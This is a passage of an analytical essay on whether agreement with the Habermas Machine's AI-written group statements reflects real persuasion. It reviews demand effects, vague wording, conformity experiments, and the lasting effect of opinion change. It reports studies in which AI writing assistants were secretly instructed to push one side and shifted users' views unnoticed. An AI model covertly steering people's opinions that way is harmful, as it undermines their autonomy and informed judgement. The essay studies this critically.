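Participants may also guess what a study is meant to show and try to help. Psychologists call the resulting distortions *demand effects*. This is less of a worry for Hall and colleagues' study, because their participants could hardly have guessed that the clipboard was rigged, and many were visibly surprised to learn that it was. The purpose of a Habermas Machine session is much easier to guess, because people who spend an hour helping to improve group statements will probably realise that the researchers hope they will like the results.

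Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested how much knowing a study's hypothesis changes participants' answers. They repeated five well-known political science experiments in surveys with more than 12,000 participants, and told some of them the hypothesis in advance. One experiment tested whether people prefer news from an outlet that favours their party. The effects were no larger among participants who knew the hypothesis, which suggests that they were not trying to help confirm it. In some surveys, the researchers also offered a bonus of 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, this increased one effect by 14 percentage points and another by about 5. In the samples from a commercial survey company, the bonus made no detectable difference.

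Later findings are mostly similar. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) covers 2,254 people and includes a moral dilemma. Learning the hypothesis changed what participants thought the study was about, but there was no evidence that it changed their judgments or attitudes. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (2026), de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson reviewed the evidence and concluded that the potential impact of demand effects is limited.

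One reason for caution in applying this to the Habermas Machine is that Mummolo and Peterson studied differences between treatments, not the level of agreement. Suppose 40% of one group and 60% of another agree with something, an effect of 20 points. If knowing the study's purpose made a further 10% of each group agree, the figures would be 50% and 70%, but the effect would still be 20 points, so their test would not detect the increase. The 2025 experiments are more reassuring on this point because they tested for changes in the answers themselves.

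The other reason is attention. Many of Mummolo and Peterson's participants could not pick out the hypothesis from a list a few minutes after reading it. *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) discusses the objection that this is why demand effects failed to appear, since people can't supply what researchers want if they haven't taken it in. Participants in a DeepMind session wrote opinions and critiques for about an hour, so they were probably more engaged. They also didn't need to work out a complicated design, because they only had to be agreeable to be helpful. However, they dealt with a computer rather than a researcher in the room, which removes many of the cues that worry psychologists in laboratory studies. A later section covers pressure from the other members of the group.

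The same problem could affect the position ratings. The opinion exposure cohort, the comparison group, never saw a group statement, so its members had less reason to think that the researchers hoped for convergence. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of mediation from the effect of making the study's purpose more obvious. Asking for the same rating twice may also make people aware that the researchers are looking for change. Earlier research suggested that this does little harm, but *Repeated Measure Designs in Survey Experiments* points out that this finding rests on six experiments, all with fairly professional survey-takers.

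de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, offer a way to estimate how large the problem could be. They deliberately tell participants which answer they hope for, and treat the resulting shift as a limit on what unspoken hints could do. Tessler and colleagues report no such test.

### Why one statement beats another

Some of these mechanisms would raise the ratings of any fluent statement, while others could also help one statement to beat another:

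| Mechanism | Raises ratings of any fluent statement? | Could favour one statement over another? |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | Yes | Hardly |
| Unformed opinions | Yes | Yes, if one text supplies more persuasive considerations |
| Forer effect | Yes | Yes, if one text is more general or more flattering |
| Choice blindness | Yes, if people take the text for their own view | Yes, if one text resembles their view more closely |
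| Demand effects | Yes | Only if people can tell which text the researchers favour |

The clearest case is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. If Owen gives a 6 to both the machine's statement and the human mediator's, he raises both averages but doesn't change the difference between them. When he has to rank them, he can't agree with both, so he may choose at random, which would make the machine's advantage look smaller than it is. For example, if three in ten choices were random, the machine's 56% share of all choices would correspond to about 59% of the non-random ones.

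The Forer effect and unformed opinions are harder to dismiss, because under both, people would endorse a statement more readily if it were well written. Tessler and colleagues found that the machine's advantage was at least as large for quality (an odds ratio of 1.54) as for endorsement (1.36). Outside raters also thought its statements read less like one individual's opinion than the human ones did, but their ratings showed no reliable difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the group's views. This is roughly what we would expect if people preferred the machine's text partly because it was smoother and less personal. It would also fit articulation, since a clear text puts a view into words better.

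Comparisons therefore remove most of the acquiescence and much of any demand effect, but they can't show how many people would have agreed with a statement without these influences. Unanimity is especially sensitive to them. If each member of a five-person group independently has an 80% chance of really agreeing with the statement, all five will agree in 33% of groups. If acquiescence or helpfulness raises each person's chance of ticking "agree" to 86%, the share of unanimous groups rises to 47%.

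## Does vague wording explain the agreement?

Like acquiescence and demand effects, vague wording can produce agreement, because people with opposed views can each interpret it in their own way. Joan and Leila, for example, could both endorse community sentences for "less serious offences" while disagreeing about whether burglary is one.

The Habermas Machine could be especially prone to vague wording, because it learns people's preferences and uses them to select drafts. Joan and Leila can each interpret a vague draft to fit her own views, so it gives them less to object to than a precise one would. High endorsement in a divided group might then mean only that the text avoided the question.

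Diplomats use vague wording on purpose. After the Six-Day War of 1967, the UN Security Council unanimously called for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English text doesn't specify whether this means all the territories, so governments that disagreed on the point could vote for the same resolution.

Political scientists call this strategic ambiguity. *Clear Messages, Ambiguous Audiences* (2026) reviews theoretical models in which a politician with an imprecise position can attract voters who want different things. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) summarises an experimental study by Nasr (2023) with more than 22,000 people in 14 European countries, in which vague messages broadened politicians' appeal and did better than explicit positions when avoiding objections was critical. According to *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), this probably happens because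 people read vague sentences quickly and fill the gaps with the meaning they would prefer.

In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues, who developed the Habermas Machine, warn that scaling up the procedure to large groups and optimising for endorsement might lead to "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They add that the statements for small groups were informative. Those statements averaged 126 words, about 20 more than the human mediators' statements, and outside raters found them clearer. However, two readers can find a text clear and still understand it differently.

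For large groups, Tessler and colleagues suggest merging statements in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine these statements in groups of ten, and then combine the ten results. People could compare the statements from each stage to see what had been left out. But each merger is another chance to drop whatever one side dislikes, and the idea still needs testing.

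People who write for approval are also tempted to be vague. Ravi and colleagues had students draft policies to maximise predicted support. Some students could see only how predicted support changed, while others could listen to the reasons behind it. One student in the first group described adding "more and more words that kind of mask the meaning". But the two groups' policies ended up with about the same predicted support (70 to 75%) and were about equally specific, so the study doesn't show that vagueness raised predicted support.

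Whether selection for approval produces vague statements depends on whether real readers prefer them.

### Asking what a text would permit

In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) distinguish ambiguity, where a term has several meanings, from vagueness, where it has one meaning with unclear limits. In the prison paragraph, "public safety comes first" is ambiguous, since it could mean keeping offenders locked up now or making them less likely to reoffend later. "Less serious offences" is vague, because people know roughly what it means but can't say exactly which offences it covers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that ambiguity and vagueness can be useful, and that a coalition may break up when somebody settles the meaning of a term its members had understood differently.

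In October 2026, Dong and colleagues published a direct test of whether openness of either kind, which they call ambiguity, is associated with wider support. They expected it would be, because people can agree on an ambiguous text and postpone their disagreement until somebody has to apply it. One of the four, Michiel Bakker, had also led the Habermas Machine work with Tessler.

Their measure, DELTA, ignores how vague a text sounds. Sound can mislead, as one of their examples shows. A rule that all new commercial developments must achieve net-zero emissions from the date of completion seems precise, until a developer asks whether buying carbon offsets counts. DELTA therefore gives readers concrete cases and asks whether the text permits each one, regardless of whether they would like the result. If *x* is the share of readers who say yes, their disagreement about that case is

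> 4*x*(1 − *x*)

The chance that two independently drawn answers conflict is 2*x*(1 − *x*), which is never more than one half. Doubling it gives a scale from 0, when all readers agree, to 1, when they split evenly. The DELTA score is the average of this doubled value over all cases.

Suppose ten readers apply the prison paragraph to three proposals:

| Would the paragraph permit community sentences for … | Yes | No | Disagreement |
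|---|---|---|---|
| first-time shoplifters? | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| people who have shoplifted many times? | 7 | 3 | 0.84 |
| people who burgle empty houses? | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| **Average (DELTA score)** | | | **0.61** |

The full method also has readers judge whether the text prohibits each case, and averages the two answers. A reader who says the text neither permits nor prohibits something therefore counts as half a yes. If all ten readers say this about a proposal to raise prison officers' pay, *x* is 0.5 and the case scores 1, the same as the even split on burglary. So a high score can mean either that readers disagree or that none of them can tell what the text implies.

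Dong and colleagues used language models instead of human readers. On prisons alone, 30 people would have had to apply 82 group statements to 60 cases, which comes to almost 150,000 judgments. GPT-5 wrote the cases by looking for proposals that would comply with one group statement and violate another. It also invented 30 stakeholders for each question, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and fast model, answered on their behalf.

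### Vaguer statements did not win more support

Dong and colleagues first looked at four Polis conversations, one about regulating Uber in Taiwan and three from an Austrian citizens' assembly on climate policy. They measured how well a statement bridged two opinion groups by its support in the less supportive group. If ambiguity helps people with opposed views agree, the more ambiguous statements should have bridged better, but they didn't do so consistently in any of the four conversations. In the conversation about energy, they bridged somewhat worse, though the researchers treat this as only suggestive.

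People had written all of those statements. To study the Habermas Machine's statements, the researchers ranked 612 winning drafts and revisions from the virtual citizens' assembly by ambiguity within each question. They left out the question about whether the internet has been good for humanity, because the answers propose nothing a reader could apply to a case. They then examined 1,706 ratings from groups that had started with members on both sides. The more ambiguous statements drew fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more "slightly agree" and neutral ones. The share of people who disagreed changed little.

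The vaguest statements had about as many objectors as the others, and fewer enthusiasts. This counts against the suspicion that vague wording stopped opponents from objecting, since the vaguest statements should then have had clearly fewer objectors. In discussing the Polis results, Dong and colleagues suggest that an ambiguous statement may fail to reassure either side about what a proposal would mean in practice.

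They also conclude that ambiguous statements dampen the enthusiasm of initial supporters without appealing to initial opponents. The published shares don't quite show this, because they pool everyone who rated a statement. Suppose Ruth strongly agrees with a precise draft and Leila disagrees with it, but Ruth would disagree with a vaguer draft and Leila would slightly agree with it. The same share disagree with each draft, and a "slightly agree" replaces a "strongly agree". This matches the reported pattern, even though the vaguer draft won over an opponent and lost a supporter. This probably isn't what happened in most groups. The public data include everyone's initial position rating, so researchers could check by reporting supporters' and opponents' ratings separately.

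### Simulated readers

The result also depends on whether the language models disagreed about the same texts that people would. To check this, Dong and colleagues wrote 20 university policies on free speech and had Americans from across the political spectrum apply them to 20 real controversies. The simulated and human scores had a moderate rank correlation of 0.48. With only 20 policies, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.76. Nobody has checked the simulated scores against human readers on the Polis or Habermas Machine statements.

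A measure this rough can easily miss a real effect. If the true correlation between ambiguity and bridging were 0.3, and the errors in the simulated scores were unrelated to bridging, the observed correlation would be expected to be only about 0.14 (0.3 × 0.48). The four Polis conversations had only 63 to 133 usable statements each, so a correlation would have to reach about 0.17 to 0.25 to be statistically significant. The absence of a positive link on Polis is therefore weak evidence that none exists. The drop in "strongly agree" ratings is harder to dismiss this way, since it appeared despite the noise.

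Another problem is that one of the simulated readers invented for the British question about prisons is a 67-year-old homeowner in Oakland County, Michigan, who wants any savings from having fewer prisoners to appear as a credit on her property tax bill. The instructions also differed. Human participants in the free-speech study were told to set their own views aside and apply each policy like a referee, whereas the model answering for the Michigan homeowner was told to think "from their own point of view". The model may therefore have reported that a proposal contradicted a statement when she would merely have disliked the proposal, in which case the score partly measures political disagreement.

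Dong and colleagues chose a model that answers without reasoning first, partly because reasoning tends to make the simulated readers' answers more alike. This choice suits a measure that relies on differences between readers, but if those differences disappear when the model reasons first, some of them may have been careless readings rather than legitimate alternatives.

### Comparing winners with winners

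Every statement in the Habermas Machine analysis had already won a vote, which limits what the comparison can show. Suppose a draft wins if it is either vague or unusually well judged. Then every precise winner is well judged, but some vague winners won only because they were vague. The vague winners would probably get fewer "strongly agree" ratings, even though vagueness had helped them win.

DELTA scores are also relative. They can show that one statement on prisons is more ambiguous than another, but if all 82 were very vague, one would still rank as the clearest. The embedding measure of position does little to show whether the statements are vague. Tessler and colleagues found that 96% of group statements fell within the range of the group members' own opinions, but a text can fall in the middle because it proposes a firm compromise or because it takes no position.

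The machine may also write more vaguely when a group's members are further apart. If so, vagueness could have reduced objections in these harder groups, even though the vague statements drew about as many as the precise ones. The analysis can't distinguish this from the simpler explanation that vagueness doesn't help. An experiment could, by randomly giving similar groups either a precise or a vague version of the same proposal. An easier first step would be to score the losing statements for vagueness, since they are also in the public data, and see whether the winners were any vaguer.

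On this evidence, vagueness doesn't explain why some winning statements were more popular than others, though it might have made all of them a little more popular.

### Clear wording that opponents can accept

A statement can suit people with opposed views without being vague. These invented sentences about prisons show some of the ways:

| Wording | Example | Why opponents might both endorse it |
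|---|---|---|
| Vague term | "Prison should be for serious offenders." | They disagree about who counts as serious. |
| Condition | "Courts should jail fewer shoplifters, provided that shoplifting does not rise." | They disagree about whether it will rise. |
| Both sides | "Short sentences cost people their jobs, but they give shopkeepers some relief." | Each finds their own argument in it. |
| Modest claim | "The government should publish reoffending figures every year." | It leaves their dispute alone. |
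| Stated disagreement | "Some of us want fewer prisoners, and others want more." | It describes the group correctly. |

Only the first of these depends on people reading the words differently. Ruth and Leila can understand the condition the same way and both endorse it, Ruth because she expects the policy to go ahead and Leila because she expects it to fail the test. The last example is clear, and everyone could strongly agree with it without agreeing on anything about prisons. Tessler and colleagues consider agreeing on one thing while disagreeing on another a legitimate form of common ground, because it can set the agenda for a later discussion.

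A text can also sound firm without answering the question. *Polistemics* (2026) obscures party positions to test how language models handle political information. One method is to call the issue a top priority that must fit the party's core values, without explaining what those values require. Another is to demand independent audits and reviews without saying whether the party supports the policy.

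DELTA may miss some of the bland statements that Tessler and colleagues worry about. For the Habermas Machine statements, the simulated readers had to judge whether each proposal supported or was compatible with a statement, and whether it contradicted it. A bland statement is compatible with almost any proposal and contradicts hardly any. Readers who answered accordingly would all give a full yes, and the statement would score near 0, as a precise one would.

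One statement from the citizens' assembly combines several kinds of wording. Dong and colleagues reproduce it to illustrate a problem in the data, not for its clarity. In the released file, the statement continues into a passage praising the group's teamwork and reporting that nobody had strongly disagreed with the majority. The researchers cut this passage, along with stray text in 28 other statements. If participants saw the passage, they were rating it along with the policy.

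The statement opens with "Yes, we should be trying to reduce the number of people in prison", almost exactly the claim that participants rated separately. The next sentence is blunter and says that prison can harm prisoners with "no benefit to the wider community". The third calls for more rehabilitation, more community punishment and fewer prison sentences, but doesn't say how many fewer.

The next sentence is a concession that there "may be a need to build more prisons" to reduce overcrowding, but not at the expense of rehabilitation. Leila would like the first half and Ruth the second. The word "may" makes the commitment weak, but both would probably understand the sentence in much the same way.

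The final sentence is the vaguest. It would keep prison as a last resort for people who are "a danger to society". Ruth could take this to mean violent offenders, so that most burglars would stay out of prison. Leila could think burglars are obviously a danger, so little would have to change for them.

How much two readers agree about this text therefore depends on the case. One of GPT-5's proposals for the prison question would create a legal presumption against prison sentences of under 12 months and replace them with community orders. Ruth and Leila would surely both say that the statement supports this proposal, though Leila would hate the idea. They might well disagree about whether the statement allows a court to send a repeat burglar to prison for two years.

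If someone who wanted more people in prison endorsed this statement, vague wording would be a poor explanation, because its opening sentence directly contradicts that view. That person must have changed their mind or had some other reason to accept the sentence.

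## When stated positions change, are people convinced, and does it last?

Suppose Martin's rating of the claim about reducing the number of prisoners rises from 3 to 5 during an hour-long session. He may have read a good argument, or he may have noticed which way the group was going and not wanted to be the odd one out. His rating at the end of the session fits both explanations, but asking him again a month later could help distinguish them. By then he is at home and can barely remember who else was in the group, so if he changed his rating only to fit in, it is more likely to fall back.

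### Learning from a group and fitting in with it

Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard (1955) gave the two explanations their usual names. *Informational influence* means taking what others think as evidence about what is true, and *normative influence* means going along with others to meet their expectations. Deutsch and Gerard adapted Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people judged the lengths of lines after several actors had confidently given the same wrong answer. The lines were so easy to judge that people made no mistakes when alone, according to Macmillan's *How Others Influence Our Behavior*.

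Deutsch and Gerard's participants conformed less when they answered anonymously from separate booths than when they sat face to face, but some still followed the majority. Deutsch and Gerard inferred that informational influence remained after most of the social pressure had gone. They also found that people conformed much less if they had first written down their own answer, even if nobody else would see it. DeepMind's participants also wrote down their opinions before they read any group statement, which should have made them somewhat less likely to conform.

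Herbert Kelman (1958) distinguished three processes by when he expected their effects to appear. In *compliance*, people go along to gain approval or avoid trouble. In *identification*, they adopt a view because it connects them to a person or group they like. In *internalisation*, they adopt it because it fits their own values. Kelman thought that people who identify believe what they say, but their belief depends more on the relationship than on the content.

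To test this, Kelman played recorded talks to African American students in 1954, shortly before the US Supreme Court ruled against school segregation. The speaker argued that some Black colleges should stay all-Black even if segregation ended. Some students heard that the speaker controlled funding for their college, others that he was an admired student leader, and others that he was an expert historian. Each student then answered three questionnaires, and the agreement won by each kind of speaker lasted about as long as Kelman had predicted:

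| Process | Speaker | Signed answer the speaker will see | Anonymous answer straight afterwards | Anonymous answer a week or two later, in another setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Controls funding | Changed | Mostly not | Mostly not |
| Identification | Admired student leader | Changed | Changed | Mostly not |
| Internalisation | Expert historian | Changed | Changed | Changed |

The final position ratings in the Habermas Machine study are closest to the middle column. Participants gave them at the end of the session, with the group still fresh in their minds, but they gave them privately, so compliance is unlikely to explain most of the change. Identification and internalisation both predict such a change, though an hour of typing alongside strangers probably doesn't create much of the bond that identification depends on.

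### When the question is a moral one

Another person's answer is evidence about the length of a line, but it is less clear that Martin should think burglars deserve shorter sentences because three strangers think so. Many philosophers find it odd to hold a moral view purely because somebody else says so, even if they think moral claims can be true. But other people can also supply reasons. Joan learned from a draft that people often lose their jobs and homes because of short prison sentences, and she can weigh that fact herself, however many group members mentioned it.

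A group statement gives reasons and shows roughly what other people think. After Martin had forgotten the group, only the reasons would still give him something to think over.

Experiments show that people conform on moral questions. Payel Kundu and Denise Dellarosa Cummins (2013) put participants in a group of actors who gave unusual answers to moral dilemmas. Compared with people who answered alone, participants judged normally permissible actions less permissible when the actors objected to them, and normally impermissible actions more permissible when the actors approved. Participants could have changed their answers because the actors were present, without changing their private views.

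Paruzel-Czachura and Wojciechowska ran a similar experiment on Zoom with 120 people and found conformity overall and on half of the dilemmas. The type of majority may also matter. According to *An Asymmetric Moral Conformity Effect* (2016), people conformed to majorities that judged by moral rules but not to those that judged by consequences.

*Opposing torture* (Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka, 2012) reports an experiment with much larger shifts. The participants were American students who opposed harsh interrogation of suspected terrorists, including waterboarding. Each student sat at a computer and expected to discuss the issue face to face with four others, then help write a short statement of the group's opinion. The other four didn't exist, but opinions attributed to them appeared on the screen one at a time, and the student always answered last.

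The 163 students included in the analysis gave their opinions on a scale from −3 (strong opposition) to +3 (strong support). They averaged −2.28 beforehand and −0.20 in front of the supposed group, where 80% expressed less opposition than before. They then clicked a button to disconnect from the group and gave their opinion again in private. The average was almost unchanged, at −0.23.

Aramovich and colleagues conclude that the majority influenced what the students really thought. But the students gave their private ratings almost immediately after their public ones, and a student who had just told the group "slightly support" might have felt foolish then saying "strongly oppose". The students also still expected to meet the group. The study had equivalents of Kelman's first two questionnaires but not of his third.

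Because the researchers had selected only opponents, some of the shift was probably regression to the mean, but a drop of two points is too large for that to plausibly explain all of it. A better-controlled comparison comes from sessions in which one of the four invented members slightly opposed torture instead of slightly supporting it. This change reduced the students' movement towards support by nearly a point, both publicly and privately. The dissenter gave no argument, so the students were responding only to having somebody agree with them.

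Students who saw their opposition to torture as a matter of core moral values and of right and wrong moved less, even after the researchers accounted for how certain the students were, how important the issue was to them and how far their view was religious. But the difference was modest. Each extra point on the five-point measure of moral conviction was associated with about a third of a point less movement. By that estimate, students who had the highest possible conviction but were otherwise average would still have moved about 1.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the whole sample.

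### Agreeing as a group and disagreeing alone

An experiment by Anita Keshmirian, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami resembles the prison group more closely. People judged moral dilemmas alone, then discussed them in groups of four or five and reached a joint answer, then judged them alone again. The joint answers were more utilitarian, meaning that groups more readily accepted breaking a moral rule for a better overall result. The final individual answers were much like the initial ones. According to the published highlights, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021), people consented to a group judgment that they "did not necessarily buy into personally".

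The researchers call this normative conformity. Besides wanting to fit in, people may consent to a joint answer because the group has to produce one and needs its members to give way. Martin can do that openly without pretending to be convinced. A later study, *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, found that groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals, but no less sensitive to moral norms. So groups may weigh the considerations differently as well as put pressure on their members.

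One likely reason people returned to their own views in this experiment, but not in the one on torture, is that Keshmirian and colleagues asked for a group judgment and an individual judgment separately. People could give way in the group judgment without having to defend a change in their individual one. The students in the torture experiment had to give their own opinion both times.

DeepMind's researchers also asked separately about the group's text and each person's own position, so someone who only wanted to be cooperative could endorse the text without changing their position rating, as Leila might. This is another reason to treat changes in the position ratings as better evidence of persuasion than high endorsement.

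### Does private mediation remove the pressure?

Caucus mediation removes much of the pressure to conform that people feel in a room together. Nobody frowns at Leila or waits for her to finish, and the other members never learn which rating she gave. Tessler and colleagues list social desirability, the wish to look good to others, among the problems of in-person deliberation that their method can reduce. Lisciandra, Colombo and Nilsenova (2012) found in *Conformorality* that even judgments about moral norms were subject to conformity, especially when other people's presence was strongly felt.

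But Leila can still see from the group statement where the group stands, and the procedure presents it as the group's own opinion. So the statement could put normative pressure on her even if no individual does.

The best evidence against this comes from the opinion exposure cohort, whose members also learned where the others stood but did not converge.

However, a group statement could add a kind of social pressure that individual opinions don't. If a group splits three against two, someone in the minority who reads the individual opinions can see an ally, but a single group statement may hide that ally. The invented dissenter in the torture experiment shows how much one ally can matter, even without offering an argument. Mentioning the minority's objection in the statement would presumably help, and the machine's revisions gave minority opinions extra weight, but this may be less reassuring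 than seeing that another person shares the objection.

Normative pressure may well have contributed to the drift towards majorities, but it was probably weaker than in Asch's laboratory because the setting was private. Small, private shifts among people who had already written down their views look more like informational influence. The information may have been an argument, or just the fact that most of the group leaned the other way.

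### The influence of an AI's words

The Habermas Machine also shows people AI-written text while they are forming their opinions. Research on AI writing assistants shows that such text can change opinions even when the assistant is only supposed to help with the writing.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment that asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help. Others had an assistant based on GPT-3, now a very old model, which suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed it to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

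Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with an assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with its side. They were also more likely to take that side in a survey afterwards. Jakesch and colleagues, who ran the experiment, didn't ask the main survey question immediately after the writing task, so that its purpose would be less obvious. But participants answered it in the same sitting, so the experiment doesn't show whether the new opinions lasted.

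A larger study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, followed in March 2026. It reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about topics such as the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who didn't. This included people who accepted none of the suggestions, so the shift can't come only from people standing by words they had endorsed. About three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and a warning didn't protect them from the shift.

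The suggestions also had more influence when they appeared during writing than when people read similar ones as ordinary text. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, offer an explanation based on 19 interviews and the records of 1,291 writing sessions. Writers often started judging the assistant's ideas before they had finished coming up with their own, then built on the ones they agreed with. Although the writers felt in full control throughout, topics the assistant had suggested were more likely to appear in their finished essays, even when the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly.

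Participants in a Habermas Machine session write their first opinions without any such suggestions, but their critiques respond to text the machine wrote, which largely shapes the topics they think about. If the machine's paragraph discusses rehabilitation and leaves out what victims want, Leila may write about rehabilitation too. However, DeepMind's machine was not instructed to argue for one side, and its statements drew on the participants' opinions. Tests for political bias in the machine found none, though they could have missed a modest slant. The experiments with biased assistants therefore show the influence AI-written text can have, but they probably overstate the influence of this machine.

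People also seem to like an AI's version of their opinion when no group is involved. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 UK adults write paragraphs on political issues. An AI model then wrote another version of each paragraph, which the writers could edit until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time, and preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time. In just over half of the cases where they preferred it, they said it reflected their opinion better.

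That 63% is close to the 66.6% of cases in which DeepMind's participants chose the group's statement as the best expression of their current perspective. The questions differed, but the similarity suggests that much of the group statement's appeal could come from fluent AI writing rather than from anything the group had worked out together. In some cases, the model in the 2026 study received only a 0-to-100 rating of how strongly the writer agreed with a proposition, and supplied all the reasons itself. Writers still preferred its paragraph more than half the time.

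Readers who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI thought the writers of the AI-assisted ones held more extreme views and were more confident. Most writers said they didn't want AI to make their views seem more extreme. But when Röttger and colleagues warned a new group of writers about such effects, they edited no more than unwarned writers and were about as likely to prefer the AI's version. Selecting AI drafts that stayed closer to the writer's position reduced the distortion but made writers less willing to accept them. Evidently, people who approve a text as their own view are not always good judges of what it conveys to others.

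A shorter exposure can also change a rating. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, showed 304 people AI-written comments on factual claims and matters of opinion. Detailed comments in a moderately confident tone were associated with the largest changes. Very confident comments also moved ratings towards the AI's view, but made fewer people switch sides. Many group statements are fairly detailed and measured in tone, so they would probably be reasonably persuasive. But participants gave their second rating straight after reading each comment, when any influence should be easiest to see.

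### Weeks and months later

The most encouraging evidence that changed beliefs can last comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it in their own words. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group talked to the AI about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average. The effect had not noticeably shrunk when the researchers contacted participants again ten days and two months later.

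Costello and colleagues dealt with factual claims, which evidence can contradict directly. Joan's view of prisons also depends partly on facts, so an argument about reoffending might have a similarly lasting effect on her. An AI system would find much less to refute in Leila's belief that burglars deserve long sentences.

The evidence from politics is less encouraging. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in the UK. Unlike the Habermas Machine, these models were meant to persuade people. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained, so an average shift of 10 points on a 100-point attitude scale would have shrunk to about 4.

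An average of this kind doesn't show how many people stayed persuaded. Four in ten might have kept their new view in full while the others went back to their old one, which would mean lasting agreement for a minority. Or everyone might have kept four-tenths of a shift, which would be a slight change of opinion.

The longest follow-up concerns deliberation without an AI mediator. In 2019, "America in One Room" brought more than 500 randomly selected registered voters together for a long weekend to discuss five major issues. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin et al., 2024) compared them with a control group about a year later and found differences in how they intended to vote and how they actually voted. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a lasting increase in political engagement. But people can become more engaged in politics without keeping the position they reached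 on a particular question. Someone who keeps reading about immigration after the event, for example, may end up further from the group.

No team appears to have published a similar follow-up of people's positions after they worked on an AI-written group statement. In the closest experiment, GPT-3 suggested more polite messages about gun control, and the benefits for the tone of conversation disappeared within three months. The follow-ups on conspiracy theories and political persuasion show that AI-written arguments can have lasting effects, but they involved one person talking to one machine. If 40% of the convergence in DeepMind's groups lasted for a month, an average rise of 8 points in the group agreement index would shrink to about 3. This is only an illustration, because the index depends on who crosses the midpoint and may not fade at the same rate as an average attitude.

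### What persistence can show

Compliance should disappear once nobody is watching, and identification should weaken as people forget the group. A change that lasts a month is therefore more likely to be a change of belief. But some changes last even though no argument supported them. In the choice-blindness experiments at Lund, roughly half of the shift caused by secretly altering people's answers remained a week later.

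Leila might remember that she endorsed the prison paragraph and rate the claim a 5 again because she wants to be consistent. A regular survey-taker might remember their rating but not the reason for it. If members of a group stay in touch, as neighbours at a local assembly might, they could keep identifying with it for as long as they stay friends.

A persuaded person can also change back. Joan may forget the point about people losing their jobs, and her old view may then seem obvious again. Or somebody may break into her house, giving her a new experience to weigh against that point. In either case, her later answer doesn't show that she was pretending during the session.

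Some invented numbers make the point clearer. Imagine 100 people whose ratings moved during a session, of whom 50 were persuaded and 50 were going along with the group. After a month, 60% of the persuaded still give their new answer, and so do 20% of the others, because they remember it:

| | Still give the new answer | Have gone back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuaded | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Went along | 10 | 40 | 50 |
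| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Half of the people who changed their answer had been persuaded. The share was three-quarters among those who kept the new answer and a third among those who went back to their old one. So whether people keep a new answer is evidence of whether they were persuaded, but not proof.

The working definition of agreement also requires a view to last, whether or not that shows the person was persuaded. If Joan forgets the argument and goes back to wanting more people in prison, she no longer agrees with Ruth, even if she was sincere at the time. If Leila keeps giving the new answer only because she remembers it, she doesn't agree either.

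## Which measurements would tell a change of belief from acceptable wording?

Leila could keep rating the claim about prisons a 5 just because she remembers her earlier rating. But that memory wouldn't help her decide whether a court should jail a woman caught shoplifting for the sixth time. If Leila would still send the woman to prison, her 5 probably doesn't reflect a new view.

Asking people to judge concrete cases is one of seven tests that could help show why they endorsed a group statement. All seven can mislead, but mostly in different ways, so researchers would learn more from using several than from using any one.

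### Asking again without the group

Researchers can repeat the position rating a few weeks later in a survey that seems unrelated to the session. The survey carries another organisation's name and mixes the claim about prisons with questions on other subjects. Participants then have no group to fit in with and little idea of what anyone hopes they will say.

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla (2016) used this arrangement in *Durably reducing transphobia*, an experiment in South Florida. Canvassers talked with voters at their doors for about ten minutes and encouraged them to take other people's perspective. The voters answered one survey before the visit and others three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months after it. BuzzFeed News' *One Conversation Can Curb Transphobia, New Study Finds* reports that they didn't know the first survey was connected with the visit. Voters who had talked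 about transgender people were still markedly less prejudiced after three months.

In the prison group, Joan should still favour fewer prisoners when the survey arrives. Martin and Leila should answer as they did before the session, and Ruth as she has for twenty years. Owen could give any answer.

Participants may remember their earlier ratings or forget the arguments. They may also guess that the two surveys are connected if both reach them through the same online platform. Because the test involves some deception, researchers should get people's consent to further surveys beforehand and explain the connection afterwards.

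### Taking the text away

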